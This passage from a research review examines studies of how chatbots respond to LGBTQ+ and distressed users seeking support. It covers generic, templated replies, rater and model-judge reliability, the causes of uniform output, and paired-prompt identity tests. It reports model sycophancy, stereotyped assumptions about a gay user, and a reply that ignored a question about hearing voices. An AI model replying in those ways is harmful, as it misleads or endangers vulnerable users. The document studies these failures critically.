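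In one example from the study, a teenager wrote that they couldn't be trans, because nobody they knew would support them and they would lose everyone. ChatGPT replied that their feelings were valid and listed seven suggestions, including therapy, a support group, journaling and time with "supportive friends". It ended by recommending a professional or a trusted person. The top Reddit comment told the teenager to give it time, since puberty might "reroll the dice", and said they didn't have to transition if they didn't want to.

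ChatGPT's reply covers more of the ten traits. It validates feelings, mentions sources of support and suggests going slowly. But almost the same list would do for any teenager with gender dysphoria, and it recommends supportive friends to someone who has just said they have none. The Reddit comment reads like something a person would write, although its advice to wait for puberty could be bad for someone whose dysphoria gets worse with it. A long list tends to score well on a scale with ten separate questions because it covers many topics. Lissak and colleagues acknowledge that splitting quality into factors can hide how the reply works as a whole.

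Readers also can't detect repetition from a single reply. The first time a chatbot suggests journaling, it may be a good idea. Lissak and colleagues report that their evaluators, who had read dozens of these replies, found them more generic as they read more. The daily users whom Ma and colleagues interviewed had also seen many replies.

The authenticity scores also combine different faults, because under the guidelines a reply fails if it feels robotic, generic or not tailored to the person. The Reddit comments scored 0.97 on authenticity but 0.11 on personal circumstances, so they sounded like real people but mostly ignored the writer's family and background. Nobody told the evaluators which replies came from a chatbot, but they found it easy to tell, partly because some replies contained the words "As an AI". The chatbots' authenticity scores may therefore be low partly because the evaluators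 had recognised a machine.

The score for personal circumstances is better evidence of whether a reply would fit many users equally well. The chatbots scored badly on it, and the Reddit comments scored worse. A teenager would not necessarily get less personal help from Reddit, because the study used only one comment per post, while a forum thread has many, which often complement one another. Lissak and colleagues warn that the comparison can mislead for this reason, and because nobody expects an anonymous commenter to respond like a professional.

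### Similarity between replies

For their second measure, Lissak and colleagues needed no human judgement. They used a language model to turn each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of the vector. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

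The researchers then found the K replies most similar to each reply (its nearest neighbours), averaged those K similarities, and averaged the results over all n replies:

S(K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ (1/K) × Σⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) ]

Here vᵢ is the vector for reply i, and the inner sum covers only its K nearest neighbours. A higher S(K) means the replies are more alike.

Suppose a chatbot has written three replies. Replies A and B both recommend journaling and a support group, while reply C explains how to find a shelter. The similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. With K = 1, each reply's score is its similarity to its closest neighbour, which gives 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.4 for C, an average of 0.73. With K = 2, each reply's score is its average similarity to the other two, which gives 0.60, 0.65 and 0.35, an average of 0.53. A small K is good at detecting near-copies,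 while a large K shows how similar the replies are overall.

Lissak and colleagues found that the language models' replies were much more similar to each other than the human comments were. Similar posts should get similar replies, but the replies also varied less than the teenagers' posts did. BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, showed the same pattern. On a two-dimensional map, most of ChatGPT's replies fell into three clusters, whereas the posts were spread out.

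Similarity doesn't measure whether a reply fits the post it answers, so a high score doesn't prove that a reply is bad. If twenty teenagers ask whether being gay is an illness, a chatbot should tell all twenty that it isn't, and the wording hardly matters. A reply with low similarity can also be poor. One of the 2023 interviewees was advised to quit a job over missed lunches, which was unusual but poor advice.

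The comparison with human comments is also somewhat unfair to the chatbots, because each set of chatbot replies had a single author, while the comments came from many people with different habits and histories. A school counsellor who answered hundreds of posts would repeat herself too. The study would have needed a person who answered many posts to separate the effect of having a single author from the effect of being a chatbot.

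### Templates in later models

Newer research has looked at the structure of replies instead of their wording. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided supportive messages into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing what the person said, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. They then represented each message as a sequence of tactics and looked for a pattern that fitted as many messages as possible.

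The pattern starts with an optional expression of emotion ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). Paraphrase and validation follow in any order, then perhaps encouragement, and then advice or information linked back to the person's situation. Longer replies alternate between more comfort and more advice. In the first of two studies, which used 101 Reddit posts, the pattern fitted between 83% and 90% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 40% of replies by people with a degree in psychology or a related field.

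A template can fit the data researchers used to build it simply because they tuned it to those data. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore tested theirs again on replies to 1,000 other posts.

| Writer | Replies that fitted the template, second study |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% |

The difference between models and people is probably real, but the experiment exaggerates it. In the first study, the researchers gave the models one fixed instruction, to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, while the human writers had no word limit. The Reddit commenters in the second study had no instructions, and 68.2% of their comments included something about the commenter's own life. A comment that opens that way can't fit the template. The models in the first study never claimed personal experience, and most users would find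 it strange if a chatbot said it had had a similar childhood.

Templated replies aren't always generic in content. In the second study, at least 95% of the models' replies paraphrased what the person had written. But a reply can mention that someone's parents are religious and still contain the same advice anyone else would get. The models also rarely asked questions to understand the person better. In the first study, 1% to 11% of replies included such a question, depending on the model.

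When 500 participants rated the first study's messages for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them, the models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 and the human writers averaged 3.71. Each participant read only four to eight messages by a mix of authors, so they had little chance to notice a template. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that users would notice it only after several conversations.

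All six models are older than the best ones available now, and none of the posts were chosen because LGBTQ+ people wrote them. There is some evidence that newer chatbots draw the same complaint. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced counsellors play difficult clients in conversations with Chinese support chatbots. The counsellors complained of repeated validation, template-like phrasing and too much agreement. Yang and colleagues then added a score for "Authentic and Grounded Support", which measures whether support draws on the person's own words and experiences. They used it with 13 other measures to assess 17 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in conversations with simulated users. Nearly all the systems performed much worse with uncooperative users than with cooperative ones. However, a language model assigned these scores,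 and earlier language models were particularly bad at judging authenticity.

### How far the human raters agreed

If two careful people disagree about whether a reply takes someone's circumstances into account, a score of 0.31 is less precise than it looks. Lissak and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

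Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On personal circumstances, pairs of evaluators gave the same answer 59% of the time. They would have done so about 40% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.59 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.32.

Kappa was 0.54 over all ten traits, which is fairly good for such subjective judgements. But easy questions raised this figure a lot, especially inclusiveness, where kappa was 0.84. Seven of the ten traits were below 0.54. The lowest were personal circumstances and mental status, both at 0.32, followed by safety at 0.38 and authenticity at 0.39. The evaluators therefore agreed least on several of the traits that matter most for detecting generic replies. Lissak and colleagues think circumstances and mental status are hard to judge because evaluators have to infer things the teenager didn't write.

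Not every evaluator rated all 80 posts, and most of the replies behind the averages in the table above seem to have been rated by only one person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reused the ratings but kept only those for replies with at least two raters, which left 880 judgements. At ten judgements per reply, that is 88 of the 320 replies. With kappa as low as 0.32, the small difference between ChatGPT's 0.31 and Bard's 0.33 is not meaningful, but the gap between either score and the Reddit comments' 0.11 is harder to dismiss.

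### Model judges

Human rating is slow, and reading hundreds of posts by distressed teenagers is hard on the raters. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' replies. Lissak and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the human evaluators' guidelines and compared the models' answers with the evaluators' majority view.

GPT-4 matched the majority 63% of the time, and on emotional validation it agreed with the majority slightly better than the evaluators agreed with one another. On authenticity, GPT-4 matched the majority on 71% of answers, but kappa was only 0.25 because so much of this agreement would have occurred by chance. For GPT-3.5, kappa was 0.06. GPT-4's errors also went in one direction. It gave a full yes on authenticity to 88% of ChatGPT's replies, while the human evaluators gave one to 44%. It scored the Reddit comments below both chatbots,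 reversing the evaluators' ranking.

GPT-4 overrated the replies almost as much on personal circumstances. Its ratings would give ChatGPT a score of about 0.72, compared with 0.31 from human ratings. A developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have concluded that the replies were quite personal. Lissak and colleagues also used GPT-4 to score 11 other combinations of models and prompts, some of which got above 0.9 on this trait. They say these scores can't replace human scores and are useful only for ranking models. In their checks, GPT-4 and the humans ranked pairs of systems the same way more than 80% of the time on almost all traits, but on authenticity their agreement wasn't reliably better than chance.

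Calderon and colleagues tested newer judges on the same ratings. They set aside one human rater at a time and checked whether the model or that person agreed more closely with the remaining raters. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half the raters. Because experts are expensive, the model gets an allowance of 20 percentage points, so it can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the person it would replace.

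Two of the six models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, passed on the ratings as a whole. GPT-4o matched the majority 63% of the time, the same figure Lissak and colleagues reported for GPT-4, but it failed when Calderon and colleagues cut the allowance to 10 points. On individual traits, all six models passed on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four, which included mental status and completeness. A model can therefore pass overall and still fail on the traits a researcher cares about.

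More recent judges have done better on a different task. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 to look for nine specific behaviours in supportive replies, such as calling the user's feelings understandable or agreeing with the user's explanation of events. Both judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Better models may explain the improvement, but the task was also easier to define. To check whether a reply agrees that a friend acted badly, a judge can look for the sentence that does so. It can't check authenticity this way, because no single sentence makes a reply inauthentic. Until someone compares a 2026 judge with human raters on the old traits, there is little reason to trust its scores for authenticity.

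### Problems that users do not notice

Asking users directly whether replies are good can miss faults that are hard for them to see. Chi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to generate almost 9,000 replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post under three conditions: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more comforting. The friend version also agreed more with the user's view of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while the therapist version did the opposite.

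Ordinary raters barely noticed this difference and found the versions similarly helpful. They identified only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained raters had judged to endorse the user's interpretation. Such agreement is sometimes right, since the user may have described the situation fairly, but the model has only the user's account. A warm tone also makes it hard to tell comfort from agreement.

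Untrained raters also seem too generous in general. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 21 components of empathy. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them, and their agreement with the experts was low. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.33.

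These two studies did not look at LGBTQ+ users separately, and those users may notice different things. A lesbian teenager may notice a chatbot assuming she dates boys when a typical rater would miss it. But she usually sees only her own conversation, so she can't tell whether the chatbot gives everyone the same sympathetic paragraph about their parents.

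## Why the replies come out generic

Suppose a gay man tells a chatbot that his colleagues have stopped asking him to lunch since they found out about him, and asks what to do. A typical generic reply would tell him that exclusion hurts, that he has done nothing wrong, and that he could talk to a trusted colleague, contact HR or see a counsellor. (This man, his messages and the replies to them are an invented illustration.)

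At least five things could make a chatbot's replies generic: training that favours familiar text, a tendency to give advice before asking questions, missing information about the user, a shortage of LGBTQ+ writing in the training text, and safety rules. Researchers have run experiments on how training makes a model's output more uniform, but not with messages from LGBTQ+ people seeking mental health support. For the other four explanations, they have mostly inferred the cause from the replies.

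### Raters prefer familiar text

The people who compare replies during preference tuning usually know nothing about the user beyond the message. Advice to confront a team leader would suit some workplaces and backfire in others, while a list of sensible options is acceptable almost anywhere. Raters may well prefer the list in most comparisons, even when the specific advice would have helped a particular user more.

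Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a related bias, which they describe in *Verbalized Sampling*. They assume that a rater's score for a reply has this form:

score = usefulness + α × log p + noise

Here p is the probability that the base model (the model before it is trained as an assistant) would write that reply. Typical text has a high p, so if α is positive, raters favour typical text even when it is no more useful. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The more typical reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, give or take 0.07.

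Suppose a developer now tunes the model to get high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best possible tuning gives each reply a new probability q:

q ∝ p^γ × exp(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which makes likely replies even likelier. Suppose the base model gave one reply a probability of 60% and a less typical but equally useful reply 40%. The tuned model gives them 69% and 31% if γ = 2, and 88% and 12% if γ = 5.

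The mathematics is sound, but the estimate of α may partly reflect a preference for clear writing rather than familiar writing, because the more typical of two equally correct replies can also be clearer. The fitted values also can't go directly into the second formula, because the researchers fitted α to the probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

### Most of the sameness comes before preference tuning

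*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of sameness, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers.

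Even inventive models would show some of this similarity, because answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In a test of 15 more recent models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Neither study included human answers to the same questions, so we don't know how much more varied people's answers would have been.

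*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines which stage of training causes the repetition. The researchers used Olmo 3, a model whose developers published a copy from each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored in Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

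| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Both versions lost the most diversity when developers trained them to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning. Think lost more than Instruct at that stage, and its examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Preference tuning still removed nearly a quarter of the original diversity from Instruct. But a GPT model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the human bias that Zhang and colleagues describe.

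The tendency may start even before models are trained as assistants. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete metaphors. Given a bare opening, one model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, one model chose a river 87% of the time and the other two chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Text that sounded like an assistant was enough to produce the clichés. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on one deliberately odd metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich, but it kept using the usual ones. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is a little too strong, since the model did adopt an odd metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it.

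Preference tuning therefore looks like a contributing cause but not the main one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can instead be too varied, depending on the model and the data. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same repetition across languages and describes its causes as unclear.

Generating metaphors is also very different from replying to the man at work. These studies mostly measured how much a model repeats itself when given the same prompt many times, whereas LGBTQ+ users complain that the model would give the same answer to people with different problems. An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, which Karouzos and colleagues cite, came closer to that complaint by finding that a common form of preference tuning also made answers to different prompts more alike. Users may get something in return for the lost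 variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing task, a model judge chose the stories of the fully trained Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the stories were more formulaic.

### Advice before questions

The reply to the man at work is also generic because the model advised him before it had any information about his workplace. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a man's family objects to his girlfriend, and in the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message as if they were texting a client. The researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots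 in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Replika. Two raters then labelled each reply using a standard list of therapeutic techniques.

| Average over both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for specific details | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmed something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Taught psychological ideas | 2.4 | 3.7 |
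| Words written | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but length could account for some of them, because the raters labelled whole messages and a long message has more room for a suggestion and a word of comfort. Length can't explain why the chatbots asked for details only about half as often as the therapists, because the chatbots wrote more than three times as much.

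The therapists then read replies from three of the chatbots. One therapist pointed out that a chatbot gave encouragement about love without knowing whether the couple had met last week or three years ago. Another said that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with the parents would show that the chatbot hadn't understood. Neither scenario, as the paper describes them, was about an LGBTQ+ person, but advice to reason with the parents could go just as wrong for someone whose parents object to them being gay.

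Part of the difference comes from the therapists' role. They believed that therapy is more about asking than advising, and they answered accordingly. Nobody seems to have told the chatbots to do the same, and many people who write to a chatbot do want advice. The scripts were also fixed, so the next message was the same whatever the reply. This made the comparison fair, but questions in the replies went unanswered, so we can't tell from the study whether asking more would have led to better advice.

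*HEART* (2026) compared people and models in emotional support conversations. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while the human supporters used a wider range of strategies. The models sounded consistently warm, but their replies often lacked deeper personalisation.

Neither study tested why models ask so few questions. One plausible reason is that raters often judge a single reply, where a list of seven suggestions looks like a complete answer and a question hasn't helped anyone yet. Readers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study gave high empathy ratings to models that hardly ever asked a question, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

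Between the first and second studies, the share of replies that contained advice fell from 96% with GPT-4 Turbo to 55% with GPT-4o, and from 99% with the older Qwen model to 81% with the newer one. The posts and the labelling method also changed, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop.

In the illustration, suppose the model first asks the man what he misses by not being at lunch. He answers that the team leader chooses who comes and that the team plans its projects there, so he keeps finding out about decisions late. The model could then suggest that he ask the team leader to send round the team's decisions, which he can do without mentioning his sexuality, and that he keep a dated note of each decision he missed. This advice draws on his answer and requires no special knowledge of gay people.

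### What the model doesn't know about the user

A model can use only what is in its input, so missing context is certain to limit some replies. Hobbs and colleagues found that some users leave out their identity because they fear a leak. Others probably don't mention their family or country because they don't expect it to matter.

The product may also lose what the user has already said. In early 2023, ChatGPT carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024, and in April 2025 it extended the feature so that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations beyond those saved memories. Google and Anthropic have added similar features to Gemini and Claude. The forgetting that people complained about in 2023 is therefore less of a problem in these products, at least for users who leave memory on.

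Memory would also change the advice to the man at work, by supplying facts he might not think to mention when asked about lunch. Suppose he said weeks ago that he is on probation until March, that his sister works for the same company, and that his family doesn't know he is gay. A model with those notes could warn him that a formal complaint might reach his sister, and suggest that he find out how confidential the process is before he uses it. It would still need to ask about the missed decisions, because the notes don't cover them.

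| What the model has | What it could reasonably advise |
|---|---|
| Only his message | Talk to a trusted colleague, contact HR or see a counsellor |
| His answer to one question | Ask the team leader to circulate decisions, and keep dated notes |
| Notes from earlier conversations | Check who would see a complaint before making one, because of his sister |

Models also make poor use of the context they have, so missing context can't fully explain the generic replies. In Lissak and colleagues' study, ChatGPT recommended supportive friends to a teenager who had just said they had none. A newer model might do better with the same post. Researchers could separate the two problems by giving a model the same message with and without a paragraph of background and comparing the advice.

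### Queer slang and the training text

Models may also have learned too little from LGBTQ+ writing. Queer slang changes quickly, and automatic classifiers are more likely to flag queer terms as hateful. A developer who uses such a classifier to clean training text could remove friendly forum threads along with abusive ones. We can't infer from these mistakes how much text any current model has lost.

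In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) tested a likely consequence, that models won't understand the slang. They collected 1,024 sentences containing 77 queer terms, such as "closeted" and "slay", from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary written by its users. They asked four models to define the terms with varying amounts of help, from the term alone to the term with its sentence and an instruction to act as an expert in queer internet slang. For each of two models, they checked by hand 50 definitions written with the least help and 50 written with the most.

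| Model | Term only: correct | Term only: wrong | Sentence and expert role: correct | Sentence and expert role: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 28% | 90% | 0% |

The remaining definitions were partly correct. Many of the errors in the hardest condition are understandable. Given the word "bear" alone, a model tends to define it in the ordinary sense, as most people would. With a sentence for context, both models could define "lesbotorium", which neither could define from the word alone. The check added the sentence and the expert role together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But users normally write to chatbots in whole sentences, so the easier condition is more realistic in that respect.

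The study also offers little evidence that more exposure in training would help. In a quiz for detecting memorised text, Claude showed signs of having been trained on 57% to 62% of the sentences, compared with at most 17% for the other three models. Yet all four scored nearly the same when software compared their definitions with reference ones. The quiz detects only memorised sentences, so it is a rough guide to what was in the training text.

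The more relevant failures concern what a word implies. Some definitions were otherwise correct but left out that a term comes from Black or Latinx queer communities, or that it can be offensive when outsiders use it. If the man at work wrote that his colleagues had started calling him "queer", a model that treated the word only as a friendly label could miss that they were mocking him.

However, slang can't explain most of the complaints from 2023. The woman who asked whether it was wrong to be bisexual used plain English and still got a generic paragraph. Missing vocabulary could matter less than a shortage of writing about particular experiences, such as coming out in a strict religious family, which a test of definitions can't detect.

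### Safety rules

Developers train models to be careful around bigotry, and LGBTQ+ vocabulary might trigger the same caution even when nobody has said anything bigoted. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025), a paper from the Queer in AI workshop, comes closest to testing this. It covers seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all since replaced by newer ones. Tint used a classifier to score each reply for 28 labels, such as approval, annoyance and neutral, but did not measure whether replies were generic.

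Tint's first experiment compared heteronormative wording, which treats being straight or following traditional gender roles as the norm, with other wording. It used 500 posts from X and 1,398 pairs of Quora questions that asked the same thing in different words. On average, the heteronormative versions got more neutral and less positive replies. When reading the replies, Tint also noticed that heteronormative prompts more often led to guarded ones, such as those that open with "As an AI language model", and inferred that safety training was responsible.

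If queer vocabulary triggered the caution, we would expect the guarded replies to follow the other wording. The observation is also informal, since the paper does not report how many replies were guarded. One of its three examples is a reply to a question about why people hate Hillary Clinton, where the caution probably had nothing to do with sexuality or gender.

In the second experiment, Tint turned 57 queer slang terms into vectors and measured how far each question in 500 other Quora pairs was from that cluster. All seven models tended to answer the question closer to the slang with more negative and less positive emotion. In particular, the replies showed more disapproval and less approval.

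The results are strikingly consistent, but the method is fragile. The questions were sampled at random, so few of them probably contained queer slang, and a question may be close to the cluster because its style is informal or its topic is sensitive. Tint acknowledges that the models might react the same way to other kinds of slang. The analysis also divides the difference in emotion by the difference in distance, which can produce very large values when two questions are almost equally far from the cluster.

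Even strong evidence of disapproval would not explain replies that are kind but generic. The users interviewed in 2023 complained about endless sympathy, not refusals or coldness. If safety rules help make replies generic, they more likely do so through the advice to see a professional, which ends so many replies whatever the problem. Tint's experiments did not cover such referrals.

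## What changes when a user mentions being LGBTQ+

Many of the people interviewed in 2023 wanted chatbots to consider their identity more, but a chatbot can also focus on it too much. Suppose a student writes that she has exams in two weeks and can't sleep, and mentions in passing that she is a lesbian. If the reply is mostly about the strain of living with prejudice, it shows unnecessary identity focus, because it dwells on her identity when her question doesn't call for it.

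A single reply like this can't show that mentioning her identity affected what the model wrote, since it might have written something equally odd to anyone. Researchers therefore use paired-prompt tests, in which they send the same message several times, change only the stated identity, and compare the replies. Two teams did this in 2026 with messages from people in distress.

### Fifty counselling questions in three versions

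Callihoo and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from Counsel Chat, a public collection of questions people have asked licensed therapists online. All 50 were about depression, anxiety, self-esteem or the end of a relationship. The researchers kept each original question and wrote two more versions, one that opened with a statement that the writer was straight and one that opened with a statement that they were gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. For instance, a message about feeling alone and pushing loved ones away began with "I identify as straight" in one version and "I am a lesbian" in another.

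In March 2026 they sent every version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times through the ordinary app, each time in a new chat, and coded the 450 replies for five features. A feature counted as present if it appeared in at least one of a version's three replies, so each count below is out of 50 questions.

| Feature of the replies | No identity stated | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged an identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
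| Unnecessary identity focus | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Discriminatory treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coders agreed on about 85% of their judgements before discussing the rest, and they answered no whenever the evidence was unclear.

ChatGPT never refused to help, and its practical advice was broadly similar in all three versions. The main difference was how often it mentioned what the writers had said about themselves. It hardly ever did so with straight writers, though it told one with the winter blues that being straight didn't affect the strategies.

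Mentioning a user's identity isn't a fault in itself, and for at least 30 of the 39 questions the coders did not consider the focus on identity unnecessary. But it is hard to tell when it is unnecessary. When a lesbian described loneliness and a recent hospital stay, ChatGPT told her that nothing about being a lesbian was a problem. Some people would find this comforting, but she hadn't suggested that it was a problem and might wonder why ChatGPT brought it up.

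The one incomplete answer went to a lesbian mother who asked how to help her daughter with severe depression and obsessive thinking. In all three runs, ChatGPT comforted the mother but offered practical strategies only if she asked for them. It hadn't done this with the original version of her question.

### The man with chronic pain and the woman who heard voices

Callihoo and colleagues classed one ChatGPT reply to a gay man as discriminatory. He had asked how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain. ChatGPT advised him not to isolate himself, which is reasonable advice for anyone with depression, but added "especially as a gay man". It then said that many gay men rely heavily on physical activity, among other things.

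Because the man was gay, the model made a claim about how gay men live and based its advice to him on that claim. He had said nothing about exercise, rejection or other gay people. Chronic pain often makes exercise difficult, so perhaps the reply referred to things that pain had taken away from him, but that would also have been a guess. The model made no such claims when a straight man, or someone who didn't mention their sexuality, asked the same question. "Stereotyped" describes the reply better than "discriminatory", which is a strong word for a reply meant kindly.

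The other case is stranger because it happened in the version with no stated identity. A woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT answered as though she had said she was bisexual. It reassured her that being bisexual doesn't come and go or need to stop, then discussed intrusive thoughts and anxiety about being bisexual. It didn't answer her question about the voices and the medication. Since hearing voices can be a sign of serious illness or a side effect of a drug, this was probably the most dangerous reply in the study.

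Callihoo and colleagues conclude that the model assumed an orientation she had never disclosed. That may be right, but the reply would also make some sense as an answer to a message that began "I am bisexual" and then asked whether something would ever stop. The researchers copied replies into a spreadsheet by hand, so they could have put one in the wrong cell. ChatGPT can also draw on earlier conversations if its memory is on, and the researchers don't say whether it was. The case is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT guesses people's orientation. Even if the reply belonged to the bisexual version, it would still be terrible, because ChatGPT mistook a question about hearing voices for one about sexuality.

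### How far to trust the counts

Counting a feature for a question if it appeared in any of three runs can make it look more common than it was. Unnecessary identity focus was counted in 9 of 50 questions, so it appeared in between 9 and 27 of the 150 replies to LGBTQIA+ writers, or 6% to 18%. Likewise, between 26% and 78% of those replies acknowledged the writer's identity. The same counting rule applied to replies to straight writers, so it can't explain the difference between the two groups.

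The researchers also always ran the original version first, the straight version second and the LGBTQIA+ version last. Opening a new chat window clears the conversation but not the chatbot's saved memory. If memory was on, the LGBTQIA+ version always came from an account that had already asked the same question several times. A random order and a fresh account would have removed this doubt. The order alone seems unlikely to have raised acknowledgements from 2 to 39, but it could have affected the rarer features.

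A more serious problem is where the identity statement was placed. People usually mention things because they think they matter, so when someone opens with "I am a lesbian" and goes straight on to how alone she feels, a human reader might also suppose that she sees a connection. In ordinary conversation, people tend to reveal this in passing, as when a woman says that her girlfriend is tired of hearing about her job. A model might make much less of a passing mention, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

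The statement about being straight was just as abrupt, though, and ChatGPT mostly ignored it. This could be a double standard, or a sensible judgement that being straight hardly ever explains someone's distress while being a lesbian sometimes does. Callihoo and colleagues recommend that models handle comparable disclosures consistently unless the context clearly justifies a difference. But equal treatment seems like the wrong standard, since straight people don't face minority stress for being straight. A better test is whether a reply makes claims about the user that the user never made. The reply to the man with chronic pain did, which is a problem however the model treats straight people.

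The study covers only one product, and newer models have since replaced the version it tested. Nobody seems to have repeated it on them.

### A larger test with suicidal and distressed writers

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues ran a much bigger paired-prompt test in *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026). They used 654 suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and 500 posts about self-harm from another social media dataset. They also used 153 posts from the same Reddit collection that expressed loneliness or a lack of love but contained nothing about suicide. They left out any post that already mentioned the writer's orientation, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

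They then put one short sentence in front of each post, such as "I'm gay." Nine sentences named a marginalised identity, including gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans, and four named a majority identity, including straight and cisgender. Two more were "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher", used to check whether any personal detail would have the same effect. A final version of each post had no added sentence.

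The researchers gave every version to two commercial models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and to four that anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-mini and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. Each model answered under two prompts. One asked only for a helpful and empathetic reply, and the other gave detailed instructions, developed with a clinician, for handling suicide risk. The models produced about 251,000 replies in total.

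Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies. The main measure was distress attribution, meaning that a reply presumed or suggested the writer's identity was a cause of their distress when the post didn't say so. This is narrower than unnecessary identity focus, because a reply can dwell on an identity without treating it as a cause of distress.

### Similar safety, different explanations

The stated identity made little difference to safety. Under the simple prompt, each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and giving crisis numbers differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority writers. The choice of model mattered far more, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in about half of the posts and Gemini-3.8-Flash in at least 96%.

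The models' explanations of the distress did change. The table shows the percentage of replies, averaged over all six models under the simple prompt, that attributed the distress to the stated identity.

| Sentence added to the post | Suicidal posts | Self-harm posts | Other distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm gay. | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| I'm a lesbian. | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| I'm bisexual. | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
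| I'm trans. | 3.5% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| I'm an immigrant. | 5.1% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| I'm straight. | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| I'm cisgender. | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
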